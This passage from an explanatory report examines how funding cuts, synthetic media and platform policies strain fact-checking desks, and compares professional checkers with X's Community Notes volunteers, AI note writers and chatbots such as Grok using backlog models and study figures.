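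The Duke Reporters' Lab, which keeps a worldwide census of fact-checking projects, found a smaller decline. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) lists 437 active projects on 1 June 2026, about 6% fewer than the peak of 464 in 2024. Ten projects opened in 2025 and more than 30 stopped. There are still more than twice as many projects as in 2016. But the census counts a two-person website and a large agency's team as one project each, so it would not show that a project had lost half its staff.

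Some fact-checking desks are now looking for other income. The Mongolian Fact-Checking Center relied mainly on Meta for funding, and its founder, Dulamkhorloo Baatar, also lost American government aid for another organisation she leads. The centre has since worked with the police on scams and with private companies (Francisco, 2026, *Global fact-checkers soldier on despite funding cuts*). At GlobalFact, the fact-checkers' annual conference, the media executive Peter Erdelyi suggested that they monitor misinformation for insurers or train clinics (Jacobson, 2026, *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience*). Such work could keep a desk open but leave its staff less time to check viral videos for the public.

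### Meta's programme outside the United States

Meta pays independent organisations to rate posts on its platforms. It announced in January 2025 that it would end this programme in the United States, but Jacobson reported that many of the programmes it supports abroad were still running in June 2026.

On 9 September 2026, Meta began testing Community Notes on its platforms in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. Users can sign up to write notes, but the public can't see them during the test. Fact-checking there continues unchanged for now, although Meta hopes notes will make it unnecessary, according to the Buenos Aires Times (2026). Meta gave no timeline. The test excludes Brazil, Meta's largest market in the region, as reported in Geo News' *Oversight Board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

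The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, told the company that notes were not an adequate replacement. The IFCN, whose members have an obvious financial interest, told it the same. A later column by the Latin American digital rights group Derechos Digitales, *Las notas comunitarias de Meta y los riesgos para los derechos* ("Meta's Community Notes and the risks to rights"), still calls the scheme a pilot.

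The programme also continues in the European Union, but Meta has made no firm commitment to it there. In its *Report March 2026* (2026), updated in June, the company says it is still evaluating whether its current practices against misinformation suit its products.

Many fact-checking organisations depend on Meta for funding. Of the 85 that told the IFCN how much of their revenue came from Meta, about 32 received more than half of it from the company, which is more than a fifth of all the organisations surveyed. If Meta ended its fact-checking programme everywhere, these organisations would have to find other money quickly or make deep cuts, however many deepfakes were circulating.

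### How a backlog grows

A desk's backlog depends on how many items arrive and how many it completes:

new backlog = old backlog + arrivals − completions

In an example with invented numbers, ten checkers each spend 20 hours a week on checks that take two hours on average, so together they complete 100 a week. If 100 items worth checking arrive each week, the backlog stays constant.

Suppose a fact-checking desk receives and completes 100 items a week. If arrivals rise by 20% and the desk loses 10% of its staff, it receives 120 items a week and completes 90, so the backlog grows by 30 a week. After ten weeks the backlog is 300 items, which would take more than three weeks to clear even if nothing new arrived.

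If incoming items rise by 20% and the rate at which a fact-checking desk can complete checks falls by 10%, its workload relative to capacity rises by about a third (1.2/0.9 ≈ 1.33). A desk that had been using less than 75% of its capacity could absorb both changes, but a busier one would fall behind.

More difficult clips can have the same effect as losing staff. Suppose every check starts with a one-hour search for a source, and clips without one need another five hours:

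average time = 1 hour + share of searches that fail × 5 hours

If 20% of searches fail, the average time per item is the two hours assumed above. If new synthetic clips raise the failure rate to 40%, the average rises to three hours, and the remaining nine checkers complete only 60 items a week. The backlog then grows by 60 items a week instead of 30.

Fact-checking desks don't keep every unchecked item for later. Mündges (2026) points out in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* that most views of a viral post come in its first hours. A three-week-old clip is therefore often no longer worth checking. The shortage of fact-checking is hard to measure because much of it consists of claims that nobody ever checks.

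### Choosing what to check

Triage means choosing the items where a check could prevent the most harm. Meta similarly ranks cases for its own moderators by severity and virality. A simple score is an item's expected views, in thousands, multiplied by a harm weight between 0 and 1. The table applies this score to the 120 weekly arrivals in the example, again with invented values.

| Kind of item | Items a week | Expected views each | Harm weight | Score each |
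|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Serious** | 12 | 500,000 | 0.8 | 400 |
| **Moderate** | 36 | 100,000 | 0.4 | 40 |
| **Trivial** | 72 | 200,000 | 0.02 | 4 |

A desk that checks 90 items in the order they arrive would cover about 75% of the total score. If it starts with the highest scores, it can check every serious and moderate item and 42 trivial ones, which covers 98%. This triage would cover 96% even if the desk completed only 60 items a week. It leaves as many items unchecked as working in order of arrival would, but all of them are trivial.

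This result depends on the example's assumption that some items are much more harmful than others. In Full Fact's study of AI-generated misinformation in Britain, 59% of items had little or no potential for substantive harm, which gives some reason to expect such differences. But an editor has to estimate a post's views before it has spread, and a post that looks trivial can turn out to matter. Sorting the items also takes time.

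The choice also depends on how difficult each check is. Checking a serious deepfake with a score of 400 prevents 40 points of potential harm per hour if it takes ten hours. Checking a moderate reused clip with a score of 40 prevents 80 points per hour if it takes half an hour. A desk that tried to prevent the most harm per hour would check the reused clip first, and might never get to the most difficult deepfakes. Sending those to the Force would help if the answer came soon enough.

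### One check for many copies

Fact-checkers can cover far more posts than they examine, because software can recognise copies of a file they have already debunked. Meta's systems look for duplicates and label them without waiting for another check. Mündges reports that Meta's fact-check labels covered 49.34 million items in the EU in 2025.

EDMO's network would publish about 19,000 articles a year at its December 2025 rate. If those articles had produced all of Meta's labels, each would have covered about 2,600 items on average. The true figure could be quite different, because some organisations in the network may not work with Meta and older articles also produce labels. Still, copying clearly multiplies the effect of a single check.

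Fact-checkers have more work when false posts use new fakes instead of repeating old ones. Covering 1,000 false posts takes ten checks if the posts share ten clips, but 200 if someone generates a new clip for every five posts. Software that looks for matching pictures may not connect two generated videos of a weeping soldier, even if both tell the same story.

Software could instead use a post's caption or transcript to match its claim to one already checked, so that a fact-checker could reuse most of the earlier research. This works well if the claim is that a particular city has fallen, because the same evidence disproves every version. It works less well for videos of individual soldiers, since one fake doesn't show that the next soldier is fake too. If software labeled videos automatically because they told a similar story, it could label real footage as fake.

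People also repost synthetic clips, as they did with the mushroom cloud that had been online since 2025. One check can cover all those copies, as it can for an old photograph. Fact-checkers therefore lose this advantage most with operations that keep generating new material. European fact-checkers have repeatedly reported one example, networks of pages that automatically post fabricated stories.

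A platform's policy can keep a completed fact-check from reaching viewers, even when the file never changes. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked at Instagram posts that AFP's US bureau had checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% had a corrective note, and most people who saw the posts got no correction alongside them.

### Time saved with AI

Fact-checkers also use AI. In the IFCN survey, 53.3% of respondents had integrated AI tools into their work, and the share that used no AI fell from 20% to 5.1% in a year. The most common uses were research (77.4%) and translation (55.5%). Full Fact (2026) develops tools meant to let small teams work at the scale of the internet.

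Even a modest time saving can make up for lost staff. If monitoring and translation take a fifth of a desk's time and AI halves that, each check takes 10% less time, so nine checkers can do the work of ten. To offset the 20% rise in arrivals as well, AI would have to cut the time per check by 25%.

The survey doesn't measure how much time AI saves. Respondents named obstacles including high costs (48.9%), too few reliable tools (44.5%) and poor support for languages other than English (36.5%). Better monitoring can also add work by finding more claims worth checking. AI seems least useful for the synthetic clips that take the most time to check, such as those that detectors disagree on or that need an expert who knows a local dialect.

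Audiences also grew at 62% of the organisations surveyed, despite the cuts. A typical check may therefore reach more people, but larger audiences don't mean fact-checkers can complete more checks. Baatar thinks desks in "survival mode" try harder to reach an audience.

### How much of the strain comes from synthetic media?

The cuts in staff and revenue and the number of closures are well documented, but synthetic media's part in them is much less certain. Ryan links the losses to a difficult funding environment. The fact-checking site Logically Facts, for example, stopped publishing after losing its income from Meta and TikTok. The IFCN also points to the end of funding from USAID, the American aid agency. These funding losses could have happened without a rise in deepfakes.

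Most fact-checkers in the survey find synthetic media challenging. They are in a good position to judge, but their answers don't show how many hours they spend on it or which other checks they dropped as a result. Fewer named access to tools as a top challenge in 2025 than in 2024, although there were more AI-generated items to check. The IFCN suggests that the drop could reflect real progress or just greater worry about money.

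EDMO's network published as many articles about AI-generated content in June 2026 as in October 2025, but 24% fewer about everything else. The number of AI checks didn't rise, so it can't explain that fall. Each AI check could have taken longer, but staff cuts or ordinary monthly variation would explain the fall at least as well.

Synthetic media probably still add to the strain. Searches for an original fail more often, fact-checkers have to defend real footage more often, and matching copies helps less when the fakes are new. Individual cases support these points, but they don't show how much time a typical desk loses. To find out, desks would need to record the hours they spend on each check, the kind of media involved and the claims they decide not to pursue.

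## Crowd notes and chatbots as extra checking capacity

Volunteers and chatbots check many posts that professional fact-checkers never reach. On X, volunteers do this through Community Notes. Judging by figures in *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), from the American think tank R Street, X displayed about 41,000 notes between September 2025 and March 2026. That is nearly 6,000 a month, around four times as many items as EDMO's network of European fact-checkers publishes. But a note takes far less work than a fact-checking article, since it is usually a few sentences and a link.

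### How X decides which notes to show

Contributors rate each other's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. A simple average would favour whichever political camp had more raters, so X's software fits a model to all the ratings:

predicted rating = μ + i<sub>u</sub> + i<sub>n</sub> + f<sub>u</sub> × f<sub>n</sub>

Here μ is the general level of ratings, i<sub>u</sub> is how generous a rater tends to be, f<sub>u</sub> is the rater's viewpoint, and f<sub>n</sub> is the note's slant. The note's helpfulness score is i<sub>n</sub>, and X shows the note if this score is high enough. The software infers viewpoints only from how people have rated other notes, but these viewpoints line up closely with left-right politics, according to *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026).

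Suppose μ + i<sub>u</sub> is 0.3 for everyone and raters have a viewpoint of −1 or +1. Ninety raters on one side give note A a 1, and ten on the other side give it a 0. Note B averages 0.8 on both sides. Note A has the higher average, 0.9, but in the model much of its support comes from a slant of −0.5, and its helpfulness score is only 0.2. Note B has no slant and scores 0.5, so it is more likely to appear.

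A note needs at least five ratings before the software evaluates it, and its status locks after two weeks (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025, *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*). In practice a note needs about ten ratings to appear, because the model pulls scores towards zero when it has little data.

X displays only notes that call a post misleading. Contributors can also write notes saying that a post is accurate, and Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check? True!*, found 2,981 of these on posts that users had asked X's chatbot, Grok, to verify. X displayed none of them. So when people wrongly dismiss real footage as AI-generated, a note can correct a post that calls the footage fake, but X will not display one under the footage itself to confirm that it is real.

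Community Notes selects notes that people with different views find helpful, but these notes can still be wrong. In October 2023, one called a real war image AI-generated. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the system at X, cite research in which 97% of the notes examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate (*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, 2026). Vaccines are unusually well documented, so notes on a disputed video may not be as accurate.

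### Do raters settle synthetic media more easily?

Chrysidis and colleagues compared how contributors handled different kinds of visual misinformation in CONVEX, their collection of X posts with notes.

| | AI-generated video | Miscaptioned video | AI-generated image | Miscaptioned image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Median wait for a first note** | 11.3 hours | 9.1 hours | 11.7 hours | 9.4 hours |
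| **Posts where raters reached consensus on a note** | 36.2% | 29.5% | 30.5% | 28.4% |
| **Average number of notes needed for consensus** | 1.26 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.47 |
| **Notes rated helpful, apparently among those with a verdict** | 81.4% | 71.1% | 69.4% | 66.8% |

AI-generated videos take about two hours longer to receive a first note, but raters then reach consensus on them more often. This advantage is much smaller for images, where raters reach consensus on edited pictures as often as on AI-generated ones (30.4%).

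Raters can also reach consensus that a note is unhelpful, so fewer posts get a visible correction than these percentages suggest. Multiplying the second row by the fourth puts the share with a visible correction at roughly 29% for AI-generated videos and 21% for miscaptioned ones.

Chrysidis and colleagues suggest that synthetic media still contain recognisable flaws and that contributors can support their notes with AI tools. It also seems plausible that people of all political views can agree that the spelling on a shop sign changes, whereas a false caption often concerns a dispute that already divides them.

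However, CONVEX leaves out fakes that nobody recognised, and raters probably agree most easily on the fakes that are easiest to recognise. If misleading AI-generated videos were only 81% as likely as miscaptioned ones to get a note, the difference in consensus would disappear, because 81% of 36.2% is about 29%. The results are good evidence that raters can agree on synthetic videos once someone has recognised them, but not that synthetic videos in general are easier to agree on.

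The smaller number of notes needed for consensus is also weak evidence, because AI-generated videos attract fewer notes in total: 1.61 per post, compared with 1.85 for miscaptioned videos.

### Few notes appear, and most appear late

Most notes never appear. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues examined about 1.8 million notes on all subjects and found that raters had reached consensus on 11.5%. Their summary describes this as agreement on publication, but their definition also covers notes that raters agreed were unhelpful. The share that X shows is therefore probably nearer 9%. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2025) uses data in which raters had found 135,000 of 1.5 million notes (9%) helpful. Research cited in *Needs More Ratings* (2026) found that X never shows a note on 91% of posts with at least one proposed note.

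A small group also writes most of the notes. The most active 10% of authors produced 58% of them and the top 1% produced 28%, but monthly activity has been more evenly spread since late 2023. Indicator reported that the number of people writing at least one note a month fell by 8.4% in 2025, but the number writing in Japanese grew.

Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that the first helpful note appears a median of 15.3 hours after the post. The average is 65.7 hours because some notes arrive days later. *Needs More Ratings* cites research showing that about 80% of a post's engagement usually happens before the note appears.

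Posts spread less once a note appears. Miller and colleagues cite one study that found a 46% drop in reposts after a note and another that found a 62% average reduction in spread. Neither figure means that notes prevent half of all exposure to misinformation, because much of a post's spread can happen before its note appears. If a note halves the last 20% of a post's engagement, for example, total engagement falls by only 10%.

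Borenstein and colleagues point out that some of the researchers behind the larger estimate also studied the introduction of Community Notes across the platform and found no effect on engagement with misinformation. Both findings may be right, because most misleading posts never display a note and the others usually display one late, so a large effect on individual posts can disappear in the total. Another study found that users gained followers and likes after one of their posts received a note.

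### How far volunteers depend on professionals

Some volunteers use professional fact checks as evidence. Borenstein and colleagues classified the links in 664,000 English-language notes and found that at least 5% linked to a fact-checking organisation. The share was 7% among notes rated helpful and 1% among those rated unhelpful. This correlation doesn't show that the links made the notes more helpful, because posts that professionals have already checked may also be easier to write good notes about.

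Professional checks matter more for claims that belong to a broader narrative or conspiracy theory. Borenstein and colleagues took a sample in which half of the notes had a fact-checking link, and found that 44% of the notes with a link concerned such a narrative, compared with 22% of those without. Since 7% of all helpful notes link to a fact-checker, this implies a rate of about 13% for helpful notes on broader narratives and 5% for other helpful notes.

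Reused pictures often don't need a professional fact-checker. One post claimed to show the damage after someone set off fireworks in a streamer's room. A volunteer identified one of the photos as showing a 2019 house fire in Atlanta and linked to a local news report.

Borenstein and colleagues conclude that volunteers cannot produce high-quality notes independently of professional fact-checkers. That seems too strong, since 93% of helpful notes do not link to one. But counting links understates the dependence, because a volunteer can learn from a fact check that a picture is old and then cite the original source instead.

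### Asking a chatbot

X users can tag Grok in a reply and get a public answer. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) examined 169,137 such exchanges from spring 2025 and classified 17.8% of the prompts as requests to verify something. The answers usually reached small audiences, so they help the person who asked more than others who saw the post.

Wack and Warren sampled verification requests that users sent to Grok in January and February 2026. The median reply took 59 seconds. Of the 29,294 posts in question, 84.4% never received a Community Note, and 3.3% displayed one when the researchers collected the data. The displayed notes had appeared a median of 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok.

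Only 5% of the questions that Grok answered were about whether an image or video was authentic. Most users wanted a statement checked. Only 30% of the answers named a source or included a link, which makes it hard for a user to tell whether an answer is based on research or a guess.

It is also hard to say how often the answers are right. Wack and Warren describe a study by Thomas Renault and colleagues in which Grok-3 agreed with a professional fact-checker on 57.9% of 188 posts. The fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time, so Grok-3's low figure may mostly reflect difficult posts. Results for pictures alone are less encouraging, since Grok 4.1 Fast missed nearly half of the AI-generated images in the CONVEX detector test.

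In August 2026, Full Fact published the results of a test that used claims from its daily work. From February, its reporters asked several chatbots a neutral question about each claim shortly before publishing the fact check, and again afterwards. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4.

Full Fact recorded 39 major chatbot errors in five months, some involving several chatbots. Of the 33 errors before publication, 14 involved a fabricated or edited picture or video that at least one chatbot called real. In another 13, a chatbot was wrong about what a picture or video showed or where it came from. The other six concerned statements and documents.

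Some wrong answers looked carefully researched, so a reader would have little reason to doubt them. ChatGPT, for example, matched a video of a fire in Glasgow to an Israeli outlet's footage of a fire in Tel Aviv, and gave a street name and a date.

The other six errors came after Full Fact published its checks. All the chatbots that had been wrong about a fake picture of a Ryanair plane window now got it right. But Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still labelled a generated picture of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still labelled real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated.

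Full Fact did not publish the total number of questions, so the test gives no error rate. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used a developer interface instead of the ordinary ChatGPT, and had supplied links to posts instead of the image or video files. The use of links matters because a chatbot that can't open them may be guessing what the picture shows. Google called the Gemini models out of date and said its website consistently debunked the same claims in a later test. But by then Full Fact's own checks were probably available to it, so the retest doesn't show how the website would have answered when the claims were new.

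### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to run AI programs that write Community Notes, but human contributors still decide which notes appear. Mantzarlis (2025) reported in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* that one bot had published 1,143 notes by mid-November. An early analysis in the Columbia Journalism Review found that eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of the notes visible each day. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes, according to Indicator.

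The largest AI contributor is X's own Community Writer. Miller and colleagues report that it wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed notes in June 2026.

R Street found that X displayed 18.0% of AI-written notes and 8.9% of human-written ones between September 2025 and March 2026. The comparison is somewhat unfair to people, because about 18% of their notes said a post was not misleading, and X never displays those. Without them, the human rate would be about 10.8%. The AI programs also chose from posts users had already flagged, which are probably better candidates for a note.

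Li and Bakker compared AI and human notes on the same posts. Their system used Grok-4-fast to gather evidence and GPT-5-mini to write the notes. X displayed 13% of the system's 1,614 notes and 18% of the 1,332 human notes, the reverse of R Street's result. Timing is the likely reason, because 66% of the human notes appeared before the AI notes on the same post, and the human notes collected more ratings. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had a slightly higher average helpfulness score (0.21 compared with 0.18).

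Li and Bakker's system had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. It couldn't run a reverse image search or read Google's SynthID watermark. Raters also called its notes unnecessary more often than human notes (36.6% compared with 25.7%), often because it had treated a joke as a serious claim. This is a particular weakness for synthetic media, much of which starts as satire.

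X's Community Writer has a check for reused media. If a draft note says that a picture is out of context, a model compares screenshots of the post and the cited page, and the page must contain exactly the same picture. This should prevent some false matches, but it doesn't help with new synthetic pictures.

AI can write notes quickly, but people still have to rate them. R Street found that AI notes took about as long as human notes to get a verdict, with a median of 6.0 hours compared with 6.3. Rating AI notes was a more efficient use of people's time, with 304 ratings for each displayed note compared with 908 for human notes. X's Community Writer also deletes its own notes if early ratings suggest they will fail.

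Miller and colleagues describe AI notes as an addition to human work, and the number of notes displayed each day grew by 86% in the year to September 2026. But if the Community Writer still wrote 52% of them in September, the number from everyone else fell by about 11% over the year. Some volunteers may be leaving posts to the AI, while others may just have stopped writing, since the number of active authors was already falling in 2025.

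X is also trying collaborative notes, in which a language model drafts a note on a flagged post and contributors rate the draft (*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, 2026).

### When each source relies on the others

Professional fact-checkers, volunteers and chatbots increasingly use each other's work. Grok and one Gemini model corrected their answers about several fake images by citing Full Fact's articles. In Li and Bakker's trial, 3.9% of AI-written notes linked to the fact-checking site Snopes, compared with 0.7% of human notes. Human writers linked to Grok (2.6%) more often than to Snopes. R Street also found that AI writers often cited Snopes, AFP Fact Check and PolitiFact.

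Chrysidis and colleagues found the same habit in CONVEX. About 9% of the notes on AI-generated images and 12% of those on AI-generated videos mentioned a specific AI system. Grok accounted for 47% of the mentions across all image notes, ChatGPT for 16% and Gemini for 14.5%. Some notes mention the system that made the picture, while others link to a chatbot's answer as evidence that the picture is fake.

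Suppose that a professional checks a picture, Grok repeats the result and a volunteer cites Grok in a note. Only one person has investigated the picture, although a reader seems to have three sources. This repetition spreads a good check with little extra work if the professional was right. But when no professional has checked the picture, the volunteer may be citing a chatbot's guess. X's Community Writer also uses Grok models, so the same mistake could appear in a reply to a user, an AI-written note and the evidence for a human-written note.

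Both notes and chatbot answers would therefore probably get worse if professionals published fewer checks. The effect might be modest when news reports or an older copy can settle the claim. In the EviLens tests, the best system could support a correct verdict on about half of the pictures without fact-checking websites. The effect would be greater for claims that take days of original research, because neither a volunteer with an hour to spare nor a chatbot that searches existing pages can easily replace that research.

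### Which cases the extra capacity suits

The table gives a rough assessment of each source for cases where professionals haven't yet published a check.

| | Human volunteers | Chatbots | AI note writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reused media** | Good if someone finds the older copy | Fast, but often wrong about the place or date | Good if a search finds an exact match |
| **Obvious fakes** | Good, but usually late | Mixed, since they called several AI-generated pictures real | Fair, though they may "correct" jokes |
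| **New, convincing fakes in breaking news** | Poor, because few people recognise them and ratings take hours | An answer in a minute, with little evidence behind it | Poor, because there is no original to match |

A volunteer who knows the street in a video can do better than the table suggests, and chatbots may improve as developers give them image searches and watermark readers. In breaking news, a chatbot would help more if it listed its searches and stated when they had turned up no confirmation.

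This extra capacity saves professionals less time than you would expect from the number of notes. In the earlier example of a fact-checking desk, 120 items arrive each week. The 72 with a findable source take one hour each and the other 48 take six, for a total of 360 hours. If volunteers and chatbots correctly handled all 72 easy items, they would remove 60% of the items but only 20% of the work. The nine checkers, who have 180 hours a week between them, would still have 288 hours of difficult cases.
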